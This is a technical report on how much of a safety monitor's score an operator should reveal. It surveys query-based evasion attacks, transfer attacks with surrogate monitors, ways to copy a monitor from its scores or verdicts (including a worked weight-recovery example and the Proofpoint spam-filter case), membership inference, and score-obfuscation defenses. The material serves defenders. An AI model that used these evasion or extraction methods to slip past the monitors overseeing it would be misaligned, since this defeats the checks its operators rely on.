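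A substitute that takes fewer queries is the distance an input can move in one direction before its verdict changes. The attacker can find this distance by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, so ten verdicts narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, show mathematically that a family of attacks using such distances can approach the result of a standard attack with full access to the model. They also cite evidence that an attacker needs only part of the gradient. On common image datasets, knowing whether to raise or lower the most influential 20 to 30 per cent of the features is enough for a success rate above 70 per cent.

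### Query counts on image classifiers

Published query counts are only comparable if the attacks have the same goal and can change the image by the same amount. Success rates can also mislead when these conditions differ. Mahmood and Rathbun report that one attack succeeded on 100 per cent of images and the Square Attack on 92.2 per cent, but only the Square Attack had a limit on how much it could change the image.

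Every attack in the table could change each pixel by at most 5 per cent of its full range. Inception v3 and ResNet-50 are widely used image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues report medians for attacks that had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label. The other two rows, from Mahmood and Rathbun's survey, give averages for the Square Attack, which uses scores, and RayS, which uses only labels. For these two attacks, any wrong label counted as a success.

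| Goal and classifier | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular wrong label, Inception v3 | 11,550 | 2,700,000 | 234 |
| Any wrong label, Inception v3 | 197 | 748 | 3.8 |
| Any wrong label, ResNet-50 | 73 | 574 | 7.9 |

The 2.7-million-query attack succeeded on 90 per cent of images, and all the others succeeded on at least 98.9 per cent. The last two rows combine results from separate papers, so small differences in the tests may affect the ratios.

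Part of the fall from 234 to single digits is due to the easier goal, but decision-based attacks have also improved a lot. The Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50. An attacker needed fewer than that even in 2017, because the attack kept running until it could barely shrink the change any further. It produced almost imperceptible changes much earlier. By late 2020, an attack called SurFree succeeded on 90 per cent of images with 500 queries, under a different limit on the size of the change. HopSkipJump, an attack from 2019, succeeded on 56 per cent under the same conditions.

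An operator that tests its monitor with an old attack could therefore greatly overestimate the protection it gets from hiding scores. On ResNet-50, under the limit in the table, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 19.9 per cent of images with an average of about 750 queries, while RayS succeeded on 99.8 per cent with fewer.

*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of 29 query-based attacks, found that decision-based attacks became more successful and more efficient from 2017 to 2022. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* reports that its attack outperformed 13 earlier ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed an attack to work well with very few queries, such as under 100. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

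Scores can't make an attacker's best possible attack worse, because the attacker can ignore them and run a label-only attack. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, however, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) compared attacks that could see the score of the classifier's top label with one that saw only the label, and the label-only attack mostly did better. They found only one earlier attack designed to use the top label's score alone and concluded that methods for this setting were underdeveloped.

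The result is also less relevant to monitors than to classifiers with many labels. In a classifier with 1,000 labels, an attacker can infer little about the label they want from the top label's score. But when a monitor chooses only between "safe" and "unsafe", the probability of one label determines the probability of the other.

An operator should plan on hidden scores multiplying the number of queries by 4 to 10, and not count on more. The attacker's cost is still trivial. Ilyas and colleagues give a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for a commercial detector of sexual images, so 73 queries cost about 18 cents and 574 cost $1.38. Hiding scores would matter much more if the operator also limited queries. With a limit of 300 per account, an average score-based attack in the last two rows would fit within one account, but an average decision-based attack would not.

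### What carries over to text monitors

The general argument applies to text as well as images. A score gives the attacker at least as much information as a verdict, and the attacker can still learn which changes help from verdicts near the threshold. The query counts transfer much less well from images to text.

An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but words don't vary continuously. Vassilev and colleagues name this as one of the main difficulties of attacking text classifiers, along with the need to preserve meaning. Finite differences therefore don't apply directly to words, but the accept-if-lower rule does, because it only requires comparing the scores of two complete texts. Searching near the threshold is harder with text because one substitution may change the score by a large amount, and the attacker may not find a version close to the threshold on either side.

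Success is also measured differently. An image attack succeeds if the classifier is wrong and the picture still looks right to a person. A request that passes a monitor must also lead the main model to answer, and the answer must contain what the attacker wanted. An attacker who finds a low-scoring version may no longer be asking for anything useful. These requirements probably make attacks harder both with and without scores, but it is unclear whether they change the ratio of difficulty between the two.

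On the other hand, attackers can change text much more than images. They can rewrite a request completely as long as it keeps its purpose, whereas the image attacks in the table can't alter any pixel by more than 5 per cent. Text also usually reaches a monitor exactly as the sender wrote it, while services often compress images. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested four score-based attacks in *How stealthy is stealthy?* and found that between 1.3 and 18.7 per cent of the altered images kept nearly all their effect after ordinary JPEG compression.

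A monitor's two labels may make an attacker's job easier because there is only one boundary to cross. Results for attacks that seek any wrong label are therefore probably a better guide than results for attacks that seek a particular label out of 1,000. But some inputs start much further from the boundary than others. *BlackboxBench* found images on which every attack either failed or needed a great many queries, and traced this to their distance from the boundary. An openly dangerous request may similarly be much harder to disguise than a borderline one, so an operator should measure query counts separately for the requests it most wants to stop.

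Scores also help attackers in a way that the number of queries doesn't measure. A score can change while the verdict stays the same, so an attacker can learn from inputs that the monitor passes. With verdicts alone, the attacker has to cross the threshold to learn anything, which is riskier if flagged queries bring a penalty.

There is little direct evidence from deployed text monitors. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have evaded a commercial email filter, but don't specify whether the researchers used its scores. Testers have also found ways past Anthropic's text monitors, and Anthropic's service returns refusals without scores. Neither case shows how many fewer queries an attacker would have needed with a score.

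Some real attackers don't search systematically. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing websites that sent uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade the detector. The attackers had used simple image edits instead of an optimised search. Hiding scores would do little against such attackers. Sending uncertain cases to analysts gave the company a second chance to catch these attacks.

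### Inputs found on a similar model

An attacker may not need to query the real monitor while searching for inputs that fool it. Anyone can download an open monitor, search for inputs that it wrongly passes, and send those to the real one. This is a *transfer attack*, and the downloaded model is a *surrogate*. The attacker can see the surrogate's scores and internal calculations and query it without limit, so hiding the real monitor's score doesn't affect the search on the surrogate.

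This objection is almost decisive when an operator uses an open monitor without modifying it. An attacker who identifies the monitor can run their own copy and needs the operator's service only to confirm the result. The main remaining unknown is the operator's threshold, and the attacker can allow for it by finding inputs that score very low.

The objection is weaker for a monitor that differs from public ones. Against image classifiers, the best combination of two transfer attacks in *BlackboxBench* succeeded 78.5 per cent of the time on average. Mahmood and Rathbun report 74 per cent for a transfer attack on a standard set of small images, even though the attacker had all the original training data. RayS, which queried the target directly, succeeded on 99.8 per cent of images from the same set. When the transfer attack had to produce a particular wrong label, its success rate fell to 22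 per cent.

It is hard to predict which models will share weaknesses. Suya and colleagues say that an attack's success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, especially near the boundary, and cite evidence that success falls considerably when the two models' training data differ. Liu, Zhang and colleagues say that attacks guided by a surrogate also do much worse when the architectures differ. But *BlackboxBench* tested 144 pairs of models and found that architecture was an unreliable guide, with some very different designs sharing many weaknesses. An operator therefore can't assume that an unusual architecture will protect its monitor, especially since language models tend to make the same errors.

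Even a low transfer rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many inputs. If each input found on a surrogate has a 10 per cent chance of passing the real monitor, and the results are independent, then the chance that at least one of 20 passes is about 88 per cent. The attacker needs only verdicts to see which one worked. In practice, the chance of at least one success may be lower, because inputs found in the same way often fail for the same reason.

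Scores can still help an attacker who has a good surrogate, although they may save fewer queries than they would for an attacker without one. When a transferred input fails, a score shows how close it came and whether the next change improves it, while a verdict shows only that it failed. In *BlackboxBench*, the best score-based attacks and the best decision-based attack all used a surrogate to choose promising changes and then queried the target to correct them. Attackers can also use the target's answers to make the surrogate more like the target, which is a step towards copying the monitor.

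An operator can estimate how many attacks hiding scores would stop by first collecting inputs that evade several open monitors and sending them to its own monitor. Suppose 60 out of 100 pass immediately. Hiding scores can't stop those, so the operator has to improve the monitor or catch them by other means. Testers can try to get the remaining 40 through twice, once with scores and once with only verdicts, using the same number of queries each time. If 30 get through when testers see scores and 10 when they don't, hiding scores stops 20 of the original 100.

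## Estimating how easily the monitor can be copied

*Model extraction* means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. An attacker with a good copy of a monitor can use it to find wording that passes, then send the operator only the finished request, so the operator's query limits and logs don't affect the search. A copy should also resemble the target more closely than an open monitor does, so inputs that fool the copy should be more likely to fool the target.

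Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues began the modern research on model-copying attacks with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They note that copying a model seems to be harder than evading it once. A copy is therefore most useful to an attacker who wants many different requests to pass, or who expects to lose an account after a few flags.

The copy doesn't have to be perfect. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) distinguishes copies that give the same predictions as the target on every possible input from copies that match it only on the kind of input it was designed for. An attacker who only wants to evade the monitor may be able to use an even less accurate copy. Tramèr and colleagues cite research in which copies agreed with the target about 80 per cent of the time, and inputs that fooled a copy were also likely to fool the target.

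### Three scores that reveal a whole monitor

Suppose a simple monitor counts two kinds of suspicious word, A and B. It starts with log-odds of −4, adds 1.5 for each A and 3 for each B, and converts the total into a score. The threshold is 0.5.

| Message | Log-odds | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suspicious words | −4.0 | 0.018 | Passed |
| One A | −2.5 | 0.076 | Passed |
| One B | −1.0 | 0.269 | Passed |

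An attacker learns very little from three identical verdicts, but can use the scores to copy the monitor exactly. The attacker converts them back to log-odds, reads the starting value from the first message, and finds the two weights by subtraction. The attacker can then calculate, without having triggered any flags, that a message with one A and one B would score 0.62 and fail.

This monitor is a *logistic model*. With d inputs x, a weight for each input and a constant β, its score is:

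s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The log-odds of the score are w·x + β, so each exact score gives the attacker one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and β), so d + 1 queries are enough to find them if the equations are independent. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the operator used to train the monitor. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this on two-class logistic models, they needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. In their tests, the copies gave the same label as the original on every input.

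Most text monitors are harder to copy because the attacker controls the words but not the numbers that the monitor calculates from them. A probe on an open model may be an exception. The simplest probes are logistic models whose inputs are the main model's activations, and anyone who downloads the main model can calculate those activations. If such a probe reads 4,096 activations, about 4,100 exact scores could be enough to reconstruct it. An operator that returns exact scores from such a probe should assume that attackers can copy it.

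### Copying models from Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues also tested two commercial services that let customers train models and query them online. The researchers trained models in their own accounts, then copied them using only the ordinary query interface.

Amazon's service used logistic models. Copying one that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying one that predicted income took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the two attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. For the second model, Amazon transformed the inputs before applying the formula, and the researchers had to use some of their queries to work out this hidden step, which slowed the attack but didn't prevent it.

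BigML's service used decision trees, which sort each input into one of many groups through a series of checks. A tree has no formula to solve, but each group has its own confidence value, so two inputs that receive the same value to five decimal places probably belong to the same group. The researchers used this to copy one tree with 1,150 queries and another with 4,013, and both copies matched the original on every tested input. Even a badly calibrated score can therefore help someone copy a model, as long as it differs from one group to another.

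### Copying from labels alone

Removing the confidence values makes copying slower. The table gives the average number of queries that Tramèr and colleagues needed with and without them, and the cost of the label-only attacks at Amazon's price.

| Model | Queries with confidence values | Queries with labels only | Ratio | Cost with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, two classes | 41 | 2,050 | 50 | $0.21 |
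| Logistic, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | 100 | $2.60 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 | 20 | $10.82 |

The ratio for neural networks understates the difference, because the label-only copies also matched the original less closely. They agreed with it on 99.2 per cent of test inputs, compared with over 99.9 per cent for the copies made from confidence values.

An attacker who accepts a slightly worse copy needs fewer queries. For the two-class models, 827 queries that returned only labels produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99 per cent of inputs. The researchers trained a rough copy, queried the original on the inputs the copy classified with the least confidence, and then trained the copy again.

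Copying the monitor, like evading it, costs very little even without scores, so hiding the score helps mainly if the operator also limits or watches queries. Hiding it may also increase the number of flags, because someone copying the monitor from verdicts alone has to concentrate on inputs close to the threshold. The monitor will flag roughly half of those, so 827 queries could produce several hundred flags.

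Tramèr and colleagues also tested rounded scores. For logistic models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels. For the word-counting monitor, rounding to two places causes only a small error. If the monitor returned 0.02, 0.08 and 0.27, the attacker's copy would predict a score of 0.61 for the message with one A and one B, when the true score is 0.62.

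Decision trees were more sensitive to rounding. For several of them, rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack because different groups began to share the same value. For two others, the attack did not weaken until the researchers rounded to two places. An operator that wants to make copying much harder by rounding will probably need to round more coarsely than two decimal places.

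### Exact copies of neural networks

A neural network has many more weights than a logistic model, and its score isn't a simple function of them. Cryptographers have still recovered the weights of some networks almost exactly. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 attack that copied a network with 100,000 weights using about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight. The attacker could see the network's raw numerical output.

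Progress with labels alone is more recent. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) introduced the first method whose number of queries and computing time were both supposed to grow only polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the network's depth. The method has to find inputs at which each neuron switches on or off, but some neurons in deep networks stay on for almost every input. They also found a way to use the next layer to estimate these neurons' weights.

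In a later paper, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the same three researchers (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) report copying trained networks from labels alone, with no inside access at any stage. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98 per cent of random inputs. The networks were tiny, with about 14,000 weights each, but the attack still took about 5 billion queries for networks with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for networks with six. At $0.0001 per query, that would cost roughly $530,000 and $10.6 million.

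*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison between labels and raw outputs. Its attack copied the image-processing layers of LeNet-5, a small classic network, with about 2.1 billion label-only queries. An earlier attack on the same layers used about 164 million queries with raw outputs, so the label-only attack used about 13 times as many. Because the two attacks use different methods, this ratio is only a rough estimate of how many more queries an attacker needs when raw outputs are hidden.

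These attacks are far from practical against a text monitor with billions of weights. They assume that the attacker can submit any list of numbers as input, which isn't possible with text, and that the network has a simple design with exact arithmetic. Most also assume that the attacker knows the design, although *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops that requirement. An operator has more reason to worry about approximate copies, which are much easier to make.

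### Approximate copies of neural networks

An attacker can make an approximate copy of a target model by training another model on its answers. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) tested 180 ways to do this against each of three image classifiers, using only the labels and from 1,000 to 45,000 queries. One version, which used only artificial images, was effective with fewer queries than there were images in the target's training set. Earlier attacks of this kind usually needed millions of queries.

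Oliynyk and colleagues also reviewed 44 earlier papers, and every one that compared the two kinds of output found that probabilities produced better copies than labels. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) found the same for attackers who can send few queries. With probabilities and 5,000 queries, its copy of an image classifier was about 89 per cent accurate, close to the original's 94 per cent. Those probabilities covered ten classes, whereas a safety monitor's score is a single number, so it may help an attacker less.

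Oliynyk and colleagues found that their copies reproduced the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. This is reassuring for operators, because an attacker wants to find the monitor's mistakes, specifically the unsafe requests it wrongly passes. A copy that matches the monitor on 95 per cent of messages could therefore still be a poor guide to those mistakes. It might be more useful for finding new ones, since an attacker can look for wording that lowers the copy's score and hope that the same wording works on the monitor.

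There is less research on text monitors. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports approximating the safety filtering of commercial chatbots from their visible responses for less than $85 in query fees. *Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) describes approximating the refusal decision that safety training builds into a language model, but this required access to the model's weights.

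### How Proofpoint's spam scores reached outsiders

The best-documented copy of a deployed text monitor is of a spam filter made by Proofpoint, an email security company. Its Email Protection product added a header with detailed spam scores to the messages it processed. Headers are lines of technical information that email programs normally hide. Customers used this one to see how the filter had scored their mail.

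The header also reached people outside those companies. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the filter could pass the message to the customer's mail server, which returned it to the sender as undeliverable with the header still included. The sender could then read the filter's scores for their own email.

Researchers at Silent Break Security collected these scores and trained a copy of the filter on them, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that they used what they learned from the copy to write malicious emails that the live system didn't detect. The flaw was added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities in March 2020 as CVE-2019-20634. The entry, which OpenCVE (2020) reproduces, covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019 and says that the scores made it possible to build a "copy-cat" model.

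Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low severity. It said the copied score was an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a newer engine, which updated its model continuously and separately for each recipient, so an attacker couldn't copy it from a batch of collected scores. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and other parts of its system looked for viruses and malware.

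This reply is partly convincing. A copy of one engine is less useful when several engines contribute to the decision, and it becomes outdated as the rules change. But the reply contains no denial that the researchers copied the engine, and an interim score can still help an attacker if it tends to rise and fall with the final one. Customers who relied on the older engine alone had less protection than the average customer.

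Proofpoint mainly recommended rejecting mail for addresses that don't exist, so that customers' servers would no longer return messages with scores attached. It also told customers that they could remove the header, which would stop them from seeing the scores in other software but wouldn't make the filter less effective. If customers had removed only the header, outsiders could probably still have inferred a verdict, because a message returned by the customer's own server must have got through the filter.

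Proofpoint gave the scores to its customers, whose mail servers passed them on, so attackers could get the scores without anyone at Proofpoint deciding to share them. An operator that releases scores to developers should check where the scores go next, including error messages, exported logs and any response that a developer's software might forward to a user.

### Testing how useful a copy would be

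An operator can estimate its own risk by asking testers to copy its monitor, once from scores and once from verdicts, with the same number of queries. The rate at which a copy agrees with the monitor is a poor measure of the copy's value when the monitor flags few messages. For example, at a threshold of 0.2, a useless copy that passed every message would agree with the shop's monitor 96 per cent of the time.

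Testers learn more by searching each copy for unsafe requests that it lets through, then sending those requests to the real monitor. They should do the same with a good open monitor for comparison. The invented results below are for 100 requests found on each model.

| Model searched | Requests that also pass the real monitor |
|---|---|
| Open monitor | 40 |
| Copy made from verdicts | 48 |
| Copy made from scores | 75 |

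Here, copying from verdicts gives an attacker only 8 more successes than using the open monitor, while copying from scores gives 35 more, so this operator has a strong reason to withhold its scores. If the open monitor had already given the attacker 70 successes, copying would hardly matter.

Repeating the test with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 queries shows how many an attacker needs to make a useful copy. The operator should also resend the successful requests after the monitor's next update. If most of them fail, an attacker would have to keep making new copies.

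### Finding out whether a conversation trained the monitor

Scores can also reveal information about a monitor's training data. In a *membership inference attack*, someone who already has a piece of text tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. This is a serious privacy risk for monitors that detect users in distress, because companies may train them on real conversations about self-harm or mental illness.

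In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on monitors they had trained themselves. They compared the target monitor's confidence in the correct label with that of a second monitor trained on similar data. If the second monitor gives an ambiguous conversation a 55 per cent chance of showing distress and the target gives it 95 per cent, the target may have memorised that conversation during training. The researchers concentrated on ambiguous conversations because clear-cut ones reveal less, since both monitors would be confident about them anyway.

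For a monitor that detects users who may need emotional support, the attack correctly identified 19 per cent of the training conversations labeled as showing distress, with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The share of its identifications that are correct also depends on the base rate. If 100 of an attacker's 1,000 conversations were training data, the attack would correctly identify 19 and wrongly identify 45 others.

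The attack as tested needs scores, because both of the main methods that Hughes and colleagues used start from the probability that the target gives to the correct label. A verdict would be the same whether that probability was 55 or 95 per cent. Hiding the score would therefore stop these particular attacks, but might not stop every attack of this kind. Hughes and colleagues didn't test a version that uses only verdicts, but they cite earlier research on membership inference from labels alone. An attacker might be able to replace the missing probability with an estimate of how far a conversation is from the threshold.

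The risk to a commercial monitor could be lower than in these experiments. The researchers trained their emotional-support monitors on only 800 examples each, and models tend to memorise more when trained on less data. They also used public datasets instead of private conversations, and gave the attacker a second monitor trained on very similar data, which a real attacker might not have.

An operator with few examples of distress can reduce the risk by adding paraphrases of them to the training data instead of repeating them. Adding paraphrases made the attack less successful and improved the monitor's accuracy, while repeating each example made the attack considerably more successful.

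Operators that still want to return scores could add random noise to them, a defense that Hughes and colleagues tested. Small amounts of noise reduced the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 percentage points and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. With more noise, the AUC for one model fell from 0.87 to 0.70. They didn't test an attacker who submits the same conversation many times and averages the scores. Averaging would remove much of the noise unless the monitor always returned the same noisy score for the same text.

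## Choosing how much of the score to release

An operator can release something between an exact score and a bare verdict. It can round the score, sort it into a few named bands, add random noise, or alter it to misdirect an attacker's search. The operator normally still returns an accurate verdict in each case, so an attacker can ignore the rest and run a decision-based attack. These options therefore can't protect a monitor better than a bare verdict does, and they are worth using only if honest readers get more from them than from a verdict.

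### Rounding

The attacker in the earlier example has ten possible edits and has to find two that together get a flagged input below a threshold of 0.5. With exact scores, this takes 11 queries. The table shows what the attacker would see for some of the inputs under three other forms of release. The four bands are very high (above 0.9), high (0.5 to 0.9), low (0.1 to 0.5) and very low (below 0.1). The last column uses a defense, described later, that reverses the scores.

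| Input sent | Exact score | One decimal place | Four bands | Reversed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.971 | 1.0 | Very high | 0.924 |
| With the 1.0 edit | 0.924 | 0.9 | Very high | 0.971 |
| With the 1.6 edit | 0.870 | 0.9 | High | 0.984 |
| With the 1.8 edit | 0.846 | 0.8 | High | 0.987 |
| With the 2.0 edit | 0.818 | 0.8 | High | 0.989 |
| With the 1.8 and 2.0 edits | 0.426 | 0.4 | Low | 0.003 |

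Rounding to one decimal place doesn't slow this attacker. Only the two strongest edits bring the score down to 0.8, so the attacker combines them and still passes on the eleventh query. Rounding to steps of 0.2 gives the four strongest edits the same score. That leaves six pairs to try, two of which work, so the attacker needs about 12 queries on average. Rounding was similarly weak against copying in Tramèr and colleagues' tests, where scores rounded to two decimal places still gave much better copies than labels did.

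Rounding hinders a search more when the search relies on tiny changes. In the finite-difference example, the scores 0.902 and 0.898 both round to 0.90, so the slope appears to be zero. But the attacker can make the change five times as large, which gives scores of about 0.91 and 0.89 if the slope stays the same.

Rounding hurts honest readers most when scores are near 0 or 1. The homework helper's threshold is 0.01, but rounding to one decimal place turns every score below 0.05 into zero. Two decimal places can also be too few. For the monitor calibrated on half-unsafe data, a rounded score of 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995. If 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, those two scores correspond to probabilities of about 6 and 17 per cent, which are on opposite sides of a 10 per cent threshold. An operator can avoid this by rounding the log-odds instead, which gives finer steps near 0 and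 1, but the attacker gets the finer steps too.

### Named bands

Four bands give at most two bits of information per query, compared with at most one for a binary verdict. They also give an attacker two boundaries to probe besides the threshold.

Only the boundary at 0.9 in the table helps the attacker. A binary verdict is "flagged" for all ten single edits, but with bands, the four strongest edits move the input from "very high" to "high". The attacker needs about 12 queries, as with steps of 0.2. This result depends on where the boundary falls. If the top band started at 0.96, nine of the ten edits would move the input out of it, and the attacker would do better to guess pairs of edits.

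The boundary at 0.1 creates a different problem because both bands next to it pass. An attacker can test changes there without triggering a flag, then try the useful ones on a flagged input. An operator can prevent this by putting every passing score in a single band and dividing only the flagged ones.

Hiding differences among low scores would hurt developers who want a stricter threshold than the provider's. With the four bands in the table, the crime fiction site can still use its threshold of 0.1. The homework helper should block a message scored 0.05 and pass one scored 0.002, but both fall in the "very low" band. It would have to either pass the whole band or block it, and blocking it would turn away almost all its users.

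Bands lose no useful information if their boundaries match the scores at which readers change what they do. For example, three bands are enough for a developer that passes, reviews or blocks each message and has the staff to review the whole middle band. Each additional developer with a different threshold needs another boundary, so a provider with hundreds of customers would release something close to the full score.

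The operator can also calibrate bands by measuring and publishing the share of messages in each band that are unsafe, so that "high" comes with a figure such as 65 per cent. Azure's four levels are also bands, but of severity instead of probability.

### Random noise

Suppose an operator adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score. If an attacker sends the same input n times and averages the returned scores, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n, which is 0.01 after 100 queries.

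The attacker needs more repeats to detect a smaller difference in score. The 1.8 edit lowers the score from 0.971 to 0.846. With one noisy score for each version, the attacker would get the order wrong about 19 per cent of the time, but with ten for each, only about 0.3 per cent. The scores for the 1.8 and 2.0 edits differ by only 0.028, so even with 100 noisy scores for each, the attacker would get the order wrong about 2 per cent of the time.

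An honest reader usually queries the monitor only once per message and so gets the full noise. Unless the operator cuts off noisy scores at 0 and 1, the noise adds its variance, 0.01, to the monitor's Brier score. The Brier score of the shop's monitor would rise from 0.0092 to 0.0192, almost as bad as the 0.0196 of the useless monitor that gave every message 0.02. The noise therefore removes nearly all the score's value for the shop, but anyone willing to send 100 queries can still get it.

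The operator could instead compute the noise from the text and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same noise and repeating a query reveals nothing new. But a slightly different text gets different noise, so an attacker can average over many near-copies. Some attacks already do this as part of their method. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker who estimates a gradient queries many points around an input and in effect sees a smoothed version of the score. Averaging over near-copies should be less precise for text than for images, because rewording can change a monitor's true score considerably.

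Giving near-copies the same noise doesn't solve the problem either, because the attacker only needs the difference between their scores. If two versions score 0.971 and 0.964 and the operator adds 0.02 to both, the difference is still 0.007.

### Random Logit Scaling

Adding noise can also change a classifier's verdict when a case is close to the boundary. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, avoid this by multiplying the logits by a random positive number m, which they draw again for every query. Their paper uses image classifiers with many classes. For a monitor with two labels, the effect would be to raise the odds to the power m:

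p′ / (1 − p′) = (p / (1 − p))^m

If m ranges from 0.5 to 10, a score of 0.6 can come back as anything from 0.55 to 0.98. The more likely label always stays the same, but the verdict is certain to stay the same only if the threshold is 0.5. The shop's threshold is 0.2, so it flags a score of 0.3, but an m of 2 would turn that score into about 0.16, which is below the threshold. An operator whose threshold isn't 0.5 would have to scale the score's distance from the threshold instead.

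Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defense on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and allowed attackers up to 10,000 queries per image. The score-based Square Attack succeeded on every image when the classifier had no defense. It succeeded on 60 per cent of images when m was between 0.5 and 10, and on 43 per cent when m was between 0.5 and 1,000. The best earlier defense tested, which adds noise to the logits, reduced the attack's success rate to 66 per cent.

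Those results come from an attack that wasn't adapted to the defense. Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the scaling and averaged repeated answers. The average rises and falls with the true score, which is enough to guide a search even though the two aren't equal. With the narrower range of m, the attack's success rate rose from 40 per cent without averaging to 55 per cent with 10 answers per step. In a separate test with 100 answers per step, it was 74 per cent. With the wider range, the success rate was 36 per cent without averaging and 43 per cent with 10 answers, but it reached 73 per cent with 100.

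The scaling also made the confidence scores less accurate. Expected calibration error rose from 2.7 per cent to an average of 4.0 per cent with the narrower range and 4.5 per cent with the wider one. More than 99 per cent of the wider range's multipliers are above 10, so a score of 0.6 nearly always comes back as 0.98 or higher. The classifier was right 95.53 per cent of the time, so a confidence of 1 on every answer would have given a calibration error of 4.47 per cent, almost exactly the error measured with the wider range. This suggests that the wider range leaves almost nothing of the score beyond the verdict, so an operator who wants that much protection could return only the verdict.

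### Scores that point the wrong way

Other defenses use a fixed rule, so an attacker learns nothing more by repeating a query. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) divides the scale into intervals and reverses the scores within each one. With the default settings, its simpler design, AAA-linear, would make a monitor report a log-odds between 0 and 6 as 6 minus the true value. As the last column of the table of edits shows, every useful edit would then raise the reported score, so an attacker who keeps only edits that lower it would reject all ten.

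An attacker who knows the trick can choose the two edits that raise the score most and get past the monitor on the eleventh query, just as with unaltered scores. Chen and colleagues tested this weakness on CIFAR-10. After 100 queries per image from the ordinary Square Attack, a classifier with AAA-linear still classified 81 per cent of images correctly. When the attack searched in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 57 per cent.

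In their second design, AAA-sine, the reported score follows a wave, so it moves in the right direction in some places and the wrong direction in others. Accuracy stayed above 76 per cent whether the attacker searched in the opposite direction or in both directions. They also argued that a real attacker wouldn't know which defense was in use and would need queries and effort to find out.

Two later papers found that AAA-sine fails if the attacker changes direction whenever progress stops. Dashtbani and colleagues used this method to raise the Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine from 46 to 81 per cent. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) used a similar attack to reduce one classifier's accuracy from 62 to 42 per cent on ImageNet, a set of larger images in 1,000 categories.

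Fu and colleagues responded with a design that has no smooth stretches for an attacker to follow. It divides the scale into very narrow strips and alternates between two rules, one that reports improvements as improvements and one that reports them as setbacks. The attacker can't tell which rule produced a given answer. Fu and colleagues tested the design against four versions of the Square Attack, including one that sometimes accepts a worse-looking score to escape dead ends. Under the most successful version, one ImageNet classifier still got 61 per cent of images right, compared with 37 per cent for AAA-sine under its own worst case.

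The altered scores could badly mislead an honest reader. With the default settings on a two-label monitor, true scores of 0.9970 and 0.9973 would come back as about 0.997 and 0.51. A developer that sends uncertain cases to reviewers would send the second one, even though both true scores were close to 1.

### The Gradient Confusion Defense

Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense tries to steer the attacker's search more precisely. For each input, it calculates how the classifier's logits respond to changes in the pixels. It then looks for a set of probabilities that would lead an attacker away from the true gradient, while keeping the same top class and limiting the total change to the probabilities. The extra calculation adds about 15 per cent to the classifier's running time.

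The table compares it with earlier defenses on CIFAR-10. The success rates are for the ordinary Square Attack with up to 1,000 queries. The calibration errors come from Dashtbani and colleagues' tests on the same type of classifier. The last column shows the sum of the changes in all class probabilities, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Defense | Attack success | Calibration error | Average total change in probabilities |
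|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2.7% | 0 |
| Noise added to the image | 81% | 3.0% | 0.11 |
| Noise added to the logits | 64% | 2.6% | 0.26 |
| Random Logit Scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 47% | 4.0% | 0.33 |
| AAA-sine | 43% | 2.2% | 0.28 |
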